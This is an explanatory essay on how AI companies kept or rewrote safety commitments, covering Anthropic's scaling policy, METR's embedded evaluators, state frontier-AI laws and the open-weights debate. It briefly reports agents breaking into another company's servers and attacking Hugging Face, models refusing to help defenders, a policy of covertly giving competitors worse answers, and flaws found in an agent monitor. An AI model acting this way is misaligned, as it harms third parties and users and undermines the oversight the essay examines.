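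Wang and colleagues gave a point when they found a document that described a practice, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from the promise to report publicly on their models, the companies never agreed to publish evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some of the signatories hardly develop models, so they had little to guard. A high score doesn't prove that a company behaved well either, because the researchers could not see whether staff followed the practices described. They also could not tell whether the promises had changed anything, since OpenAI, for example, might have done the same things without them.

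Later scorecards have had similar problems. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven developers, mostly on public material. Anthropic did best with a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of future systems. Some companies have become more forthcoming. Anthropic, for example, maintains a page, updated in July 2026, on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended this kind of reporting, but they also wanted the public to be able to verify it.

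### What became of Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic also made a more specific promise in September 2023, when it published its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's if-then rules tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2026) later said it had hoped the policy would make important safeguards a requirement for training and launching new models. This implied that the company would stop if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic defined the rules for its next few models in detail but left those for much stronger models largely blank.

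OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first version. Anthropic kept the part of its policy that it had defined. In May 2025 it switched on the stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But by Anthropic's account the costs were reasonable, so the company had not yet shown whether it would follow the policy when doing so was much harder.

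In February 2026, before reaching the harder levels, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 lists the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious set that it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic no longer promises to take all of the second set alone. Instead, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

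Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its tests had given less clear results than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Slower laboratory trials had not shown that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time a trial ended. The second reason was that the American government had become less interested in safety, so Anthropic could not count on rules that would also bind its rivals. The third was that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

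On a charitable reading, this was honest. Anthropic had not written the rules for the higher levels, so it could have made them easy to meet and then claimed to have kept its word. It considered this but decided it would betray the spirit of the policy. Some supporters of if-then policies had always expected them to work mainly as a model for later laws, and had not relied on companies treating them as unbreakable.

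The less charitable reading is that Anthropic dropped the promise just as keeping it was about to put the company at a disadvantage. In 2023 it had recognised that it might not manage the strongest safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would help by the time those safeguards were needed. When they did not, Anthropic could still have kept its word by not building stronger models that it could not make safe. RAND's finding explains why Anthropic could not protect its weights from the best state hackers, but not why it had to keep building models those hackers would want to steal. The real obstacle was competition, since Anthropic believed that less careful companies would take the lead if it stopped.

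That belief may be sincere and even correct. But it would excuse breaking almost any promise that puts a company at a disadvantage, and only those promises reveal much. OpenAI had already added a similar exception to its safety policy in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In CSET's terms, both companies had tied their hands, but in a way they could undo. Anthropic has since revised its policy again, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

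### Evaluators inside Anthropic

A company that can rewrite its own rules is easier to trust if outsiders can see what it is doing. Amodei (2026) made this kind of visibility his main promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on pacing. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which made him worry that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with equally bad motives could take over the entire internet.

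Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he now believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps. First, companies would host embedded evaluators, which is the only step Anthropic could take alone. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

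Outsiders had already been reading Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence that had come out since, and it thought the evidence in the report was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no", which someone with only the public report could hardly have spotted.

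The terms for evaluators have improved since then. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the company's work for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an older agreement let Anthropic veto their review, though it did not do so. In mid-October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six people from METR got equipment and workspace at the company, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports, though Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises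 in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. By then Anthropic and other companies had signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Hosting evaluators is an instalment cost, because the burden on the company lasts as long as they stay. The company has to commit staff time and risk leaks and embarrassment, and the evaluators soon did cause embarrassment.

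### How fast Anthropic was moving

Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for when AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

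METR also read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's best estimate of the speed-up was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly be above two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

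The public sentence was misleading, though not false, because it didn't mention that the measurement was uncertain enough for a result just under the threshold to actually be over it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

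On the same day, 5 November, METR published a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on it for eleven weeks, starting in August, a month before Amodei's essay. They held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with Amodei's call for a slowdown.

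In its stock-market filing that week, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, thought Anthropic had already crossed it, though she had not seen the unredacted study. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

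Anthropic does not seem determined to hide its pace. In September, Amodei had named the acceleration as his first worry, and METR could compare the two versions of the report only because Anthropic had handed over the private one. The findings came out about two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, which was awkward for a company that presents itself as careful, though investors may have welcomed evidence of how fast it was improving. Anthropic can still decide how much the next evaluators may publish.

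METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is believable, but the cuts are poor evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company that wanted to slow the race and one that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would both make them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the study and thought even this version was worth having, though he would have preferred fewer redactions.

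More troubling, Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. It did so midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The check would have been a good test of sincerity, since compute is AI companies' scarcest resource and Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to the risks. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as commercial secrecy, but it could still let METR see the figures and publish a single percentage.

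Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

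Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's November findings show that friendly evaluators can still report unwelcome results. But the point about authority still holds, for the reason Karpf gave. No government requires Anthropic to host METR, so the company can end the arrangement at any time. Ending it would damage Anthropic's reputation, which gives METR some protection, though less than a law would.

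### A delay and a waiting period

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut. The essay sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI and then describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily. Amodei rejects the idea that Anthropic is simply racing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He argues that a successful company can set an example that others have to follow. When people choose Anthropic over a rival because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the rival, which he says usually then becomes much more interested in the practice. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is only sometimes true.

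The biggest sacrifice among the new steps is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is mainly to secure its weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

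If six weeks is a large part of Anthropic's lead, the delay is a real loss that the company cannot recover. But Anthropic also benefited from it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems during the delay. A selfish company might also want to fix such issues before training a model worth billions. The size of the loss also depends on how Anthropic used the chips in the meantime, since it could have used them to improve its existing models or serve more customers. Investors did not seem worried. The shares were up about 8% early on the day the essay appeared, though the rise may have had other causes.

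The other new step is a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, to keep it from immediately speeding up work on its successor. In the same essay, Amodei recommends that a law initially set the period at perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen it. He calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step.

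Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the companies to stop altogether, was nearly speechless at this. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 more days. This calculation favors Amodei by assuming that no progress happens during the waits. Waits of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends for everyone, would give 360 to 540 days.

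Amodei thinks a wait of two or three months is right if his competitors have to observe it too, but he offers two weeks if they do not. That difference is a fair measure of how much he is willing to do alone. A sincere leader who feared falling behind might make that choice, but so might one who wanted credit for a waiting period without giving up much, particularly if the company's researchers would have spent part of those two weeks testing the new model anyway. Anthropic can also end the experiment at any time. The waiting period is therefore weaker evidence of Amodei's motives than the six-week delay is. It may be most useful as a trial run that could show whether such a rule is workable before a government imposes a longer one.

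Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. The company loses sales for as long as it holds back a finished model, and it can reverse that decision in a day.

### OpenAI's pause and the three dismissals

OpenAI's record this autumn is harder to interpret. The pause in training that it reported to the Associated Press may have been an enormous sacrifice or almost none, depending on how long it lasted and how the chips were used in the meantime. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop for a while. Its agents had broken into another company's servers, and a second attack could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits. OpenAI can't recover the time it lost, but it can start training again whenever it chooses. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because the company stated its length and purpose, and METR's staff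 on site may be able to check both.

OpenAI has let outsiders examine its safety work too. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside the company examining the system that monitors its AI agents, and they found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". A dispute over dealings with METR contributed to the firings. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

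The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to evaluators can still send them a document without permission. A company that cared deeply about safety would still need confidentiality rules, especially for information that could help others build dangerous models. But companies sometimes enforce such rules more strictly against people who have become a nuisance. To decide between the two accounts, it would help to know what the three sent to METR and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches by people outside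 the safety teams.

By dismissing the three specialists, OpenAI lost their expertise and some of the trust of the employees who stayed. Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who fear losing their jobs will say less. OpenAI could offer the three their jobs back, or let an independent lawyer read the investigation and publish a finding. It could also give its staff written permission to answer evaluators' questions, with a clear list of what they must leave out.

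## What the companies ask of lawmakers

Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they want binding rules. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy when the policy became inconvenient, but it could not rewrite a law. President Trump's adviser David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of using fear of AI to win regulation that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models as competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Several states have now written rules for frontier companies, so we can check who has to do what and which companies wanted those rules.

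### How a safety rule can protect a large company

Regulatory capture can begin with costs that are the same for every company, even if nobody bribes an official. Auditing a model takes about as many hours whether its developer has a hundred customers or a hundred million.

Suppose a law requires work that costs $10 million a year (an invented figure). Kahn reports that in August Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so it would spend about 0.015% of its revenue on the work. A developer with revenue of $20 million would spend half. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the small developer pays nothing, and the burden relative to revenue is heaviest for a company that has just passed the threshold. That company would spend 2% of its revenue, about 130 times Anthropic's share, which would annoy a growing challenger but probably wouldn't stop it.

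Measuring the burden against revenue also overstates it for start-ups, because many of them rely on investors' money. A start-up that can raise $100 million to train one model can probably raise another $10 million to have it checked.

Officials need help from people who understand the technology, and many of those people work for the companies that the rules would restrain. Companies naturally recommend what they already do. The preamble to California's SB 53 notes that the major developers had already made it standard practice to publish safety frameworks, and the law requires large developers to publish one. An established company could comply partly by revising its existing documents, while a newcomer would have to write a framework from scratch.

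Finally, requirements accumulate, as Gold warned, because legislators get credit for adding a rule after an accident but seldom for removing one.

We would expect a company seeking regulatory capture to oppose exemptions for smaller rivals and to resist rules that applied only to the most advanced models, so support for those exemptions, or for rules that slowed its own best models, would be evidence against that motive. Lobbying for weaker rules for everyone is self-interested and could be dangerous, but it doesn't keep competitors out.

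### The record in California, New York and Illinois

The state laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

| Bill | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Company positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | A safety plan before training and a way to shut the model down | OpenAI against, Anthropic ambivalent |
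| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the heavier duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | A published safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports within 15 days | Anthropic for |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | The same | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Anthropic for, OpenAI approving by July 2026 |
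| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | The same | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Anthropic for, OpenAI approving by July 2026 |
| Massachusetts Senate version (pending) | "Large frontier developers" | A yearly audit, plus an independent evaluation at least every 120 days | Anthropic for, OpenAI against |

SB 1047 was the most ambitious of the California bills. It would have required safety protocols before training began (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Amodei now says the company was "ambivalent" and objected that the bill's size threshold was too low. If so, Anthropic wanted the law to cover fewer small companies, the opposite of what Sacks's theory predicts.

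Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his reasons was that a law limited to the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Exempting small developers may protect competition, but it also leaves some risks unregulated.

California tried again the next year with SB 53. A California Legislature analysis lists the bill's sponsors as Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, all advocacy groups rather than AI companies. To meet objections, legislators dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Dropping the audits helped the largest companies, while raising the threshold helped their smaller competitors.

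Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a narrow version of this idea, which allows officials to let a company report incidents under an equivalent federal rule.

Amodei has said that SB 53 completely exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) doesn't quite support this. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still publish a basic report when it releases the model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the report needs little more than a contact address, a release date, the languages the model handles and its intended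 uses. A company that never trains a model that large has no obligations under the law.

New York's RAISE Act was tougher at first. It applied to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislative leaders to replace the cost threshold with California's revenue threshold and lower the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

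Under New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek these penalties only from large developers, who must also pay the costs of the office that supervises them, so the act would not threaten start-ups. A more reasonable worry is that it would have little effect on the largest companies, since Anthropic, at its August rate, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

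Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors who have a financial interest in the developer and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. A company that grows past the threshold has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

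Earlier in the year, OpenAI had backed a separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, to shield frontier developers from liability for deaths or serious injuries to 100 or more people, while Anthropic backed an opposing bill, Fortune (2026) reported in April. OpenAI's position was plainly self-interested, but it fits the capture theory badly. A liability shield would protect a newcomer with a frontier model as well as it would protect OpenAI, and perhaps better, since one large lawsuit could bankrupt the newcomer.

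### The fight over Massachusetts

The companies disagree most openly about Massachusetts. In July its Senate added AI rules to an economic development bill. An amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would make large frontier developers publish a risk report at least every 180 days and have outsiders evaluate their models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would check whether a company had followed its own policy and whether it was right to redact parts of its report. They would also assess each kind of catastrophic risk for themselves, examine how far the models could automate AI research, and publish their findings.

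Anthropic called a Massachusetts AI safety bill the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. Anthropic also sponsored a poll of 1,264 registered voters, and MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) reported broad support for such rules. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version that did not require independent testing for catastrophic risks or let the attorney general sue. By September, Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the bill, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

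OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI says the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators fear. Frequent evaluations would take up staff time, but the amendment doesn't require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

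Anthropic's support for this bill is, overall, good evidence against the usual charge of regulatory capture, though the company could still have a selfish motive. It already publishes Risk Reports and lets outsiders review some of them, so the bill would make its existing practices law and force its rivals to catch up, which economists call raising rivals' costs. But those rivals would be OpenAI and Google, which can afford to comply. The bill would also reduce Anthropic's leverage over its evaluators, who could say publicly that a redaction was unjustified without worrying that Anthropic might end the arrangement.

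The rules may never take effect. The House passed its version of the economic bill without any AI provisions, and negotiators have had both versions since 30 July. If they do not agree by 5 January, the bill dies (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### Three plans for a regulator

Over five weeks in summer 2026, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, each published a plan for governing frontier AI. All three want outsiders to test the most capable models before public release. They differ mainly over who should be in charge, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* explains.

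In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Any AI model above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a government agency or an approved private body. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block the model's release. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism, since an official could use this power to punish a company for its politics.

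Hassabis prefers something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. The AI industry would fund a standards body overseen by the federal government. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first, but passing the body's review could later become a condition of selling them. This is probably the plan most exposed to capture by the industry, because the companies would fund the body and know more about the models than anyone else. Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Jack Clark all praised the plan, which suggests that it posed little threat to them.

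Altman compares the forum he proposes to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States would lead it, and it would set standards and certify countries and companies. Those that followed the rules would get access to frontier models and markets. This is awkward because the reward would be access to the frontier companies' own products. It would also be a weak incentive for any country content with a free Chinese model.

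In the US, OpenAI wants states to copy one another's laws until Congress acts. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praises the California, New York and Illinois laws but warns that further additions would lead to "policy creep". He wants federal experts to do the technical testing because they have access to classified information that states lack. This is a sensible argument for federal testing, but a weaker one for stopping Massachusetts from acting now, while the federal testing framework is unfinished. Lehane also worries that a patchwork of laws would divert resources at start-ups, although the existing laws exempt most start-ups from their heavier requirements.

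### Whether the exemptions answer the critics

In August, Amodei replied to the charge of regulatory capture in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The state laws spare small companies most of the compliance work. The federal tests he favours would be stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones, and pacing would slow the leaders while letting others catch up. He also thinks AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules are.

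The laws mostly support his claim. Critics answer that exemptions can shrink. SB 53 says that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation may then be necessary. The compute threshold will also cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, even if nobody changes it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In December a new California bill, the Assure Act, proposed to extend the state's rules to more companies and place outside auditors in the major ones (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

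This is a fair warning, but so far legislators have mostly weakened the bills. Before passing California's law, they raised the revenue threshold fivefold and removed the attorney general's power to change who was covered, so lowering the threshold would now take another vote. Requirements have accumulated from one state to the next, as Gold predicted, but legislators have also cut audits and large penalties from the bills.

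Certification is a more serious problem. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Amodei's federal plan sets its threshold by compute and does not mention a revenue-based exemption. A small company that trained a very large model might therefore need the same approval as Anthropic.

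Developers who publish weights would face another difficulty, because Amodei wants companies to protect their weights from theft and the government to be able to reverse a release. Neither is possible for weights that anyone can download. A federal law could avoid the theft problem as California did, by asking only how companies protect *unreleased* weights. The reversal problem is harder to fix, so a regulator would have good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before an open model's release, which a small developer might be unable to provide.

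Kahn replies to Sacks that plenty of regulated industries stay competitive. San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants, though they must follow more rules than AI companies do under federal law. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. A slow approval process that deterred even two or three challengers might remove most of the competition.

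### Money for elections

The industry has paid for campaigns on both sides. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It advocates a single national framework instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political funds to support candidates friendly to the industry.

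Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's federal proposals.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, so its opposition to state rules is what we would expect if those rules hurt small companies. Brockman's opposition is harder to explain with the capture theory. His fortune depends on OpenAI, which should benefit if regulation protects the largest companies, yet he helped pay for a campaign against regulation. He may expect the rules to hurt OpenAI more than its competitors.

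### What they told Washington about open models

The charge of capture is most plausible for open-weight models, which compete directly with the companies' paid services and are often free to download. In July 2026, while they disagreed about Massachusetts, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned federal policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic stressed that nobody can take back weights once they are released. OpenAI warned about distillation, which American officials accuse Chinese companies of using to copy American models cheaply.

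Both companies stood to gain from closer scrutiny of their free competitors. Supporters of open models feared that if the government treated distillation as theft, it might also restrict models whose developers had copied nothing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

Neither company was openly asking for a ban on open models. Amodei wants them tested as they approach the frontier, and OpenAI's spokesperson said that China's progress was "not an argument against openness". OpenAI wanted open models to fit within a national framework but hadn't explained how that would work. Such a framework could mean a short safety test or a licence that few open developers could get.

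OpenAI later signed the open-weights letter of 24 July. This makes it harder to accuse the company of trying to outlaw open models, though it gave up little by signing. OpenAI already had an open-weight model, and the letter did not call for it to release its best one. The letter also objects to unlawful extraction from closed models, so OpenAI could sign it and still complain about Chinese distillation. The companies will reveal more about their position when the federal government writes its tests and they have to say whether an open model should face a harder test than a model they already sell, even if the open one is no more dangerous.

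## The case for open weights and the case for holding some back

OpenAI and Anthropic gave Washington similar warnings about open models, but in late July 2026 OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open weights and Anthropic declined to. Whatever the companies' motives, the letter and Anthropic's reply contain most of the arguments about what releasing weights would do.

### The letter for open weights

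Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted the letter. The model came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost, and anyone could download it. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese companies that it accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. It was also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, by Willison's count.

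*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* begins with the history of software. In the 1980s most people in the business believed that software would improve only if companies kept tight control of their code. Programmers who shared their code proved them wrong, and shared code now supports most of the internet. It predicts that open models will do the same for AI.

They argue first that a start-up or a university could build on a strong model without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. A clinic that wants to sort its post, for example, does not need the best model. They also expect more competition, because when many companies can run the same model, the firms that sell chips, cloud services and applications have to compete for the work too. A business with its own copy of a model can also keep its data on its own systems, and it loses nothing if a supplier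 raises prices or withdraws a product. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, presents open models as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarian governments.

The other two arguments are about safety. Attackers already use advanced AI, so the signatories want defenders to have models of similar ability. During the Hugging Face attack, for example, Claude Opus and Fable refused to help with much of the staff's response, according to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*. The signatories also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many researchers can examine an open model, find its faults and build better safeguards.

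They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", chiefly the developer's loss of control, but think prohibition is the wrong response. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get compute, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for fraud, where a regulator can watch the losses and respond, but much less so for a pandemic, which would have to happen before it could justify protections.

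### Good intentions and government

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a more political argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but he thinks this fear has led people to assume, without much thought, that a few private companies should decide who may work at the frontier of AI.

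Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski is bothered less by the decision than by the company's assumption that it had the right to make it. He argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he considers many of the people who run these companies thoughtful and serious.

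Like Karpf's objection to self-policing, Konwinski's argument holds even if every leader is sincere. But instead of stricter regulators, Konwinski wants a "research commons", a publicly and charitably funded institution with enough compute for independent scientists to work at the frontier. He explicitly rejects the idea of openness at all costs. His argument is a better case against private control than for downloadable weights, because an elected government could also decide which models to hold back.

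### Developers outside American law

Another argument against restrictions is that they would miss the people they are aimed at. Raffi Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) points out that a company can cut off only its own customers, because that power comes from its contracts with them. He thinks the attackers Amodei worries about were never customers. The US government also has little power over most developers of the best open models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the French company Mistral.

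Krikorian goes too far about the customers. A criminal can open an account, so Anthropic screens requests and closes accounts. But closing an account achieves little if the criminal can download an equally good model instead.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the law could still do much to limit access to unsafe open models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but he would ban any model that failed a safety assessment. People usually get weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A determined criminal might still find a copy of a banned model, just as some criminals find guns where guns are illegal, but most people would not.

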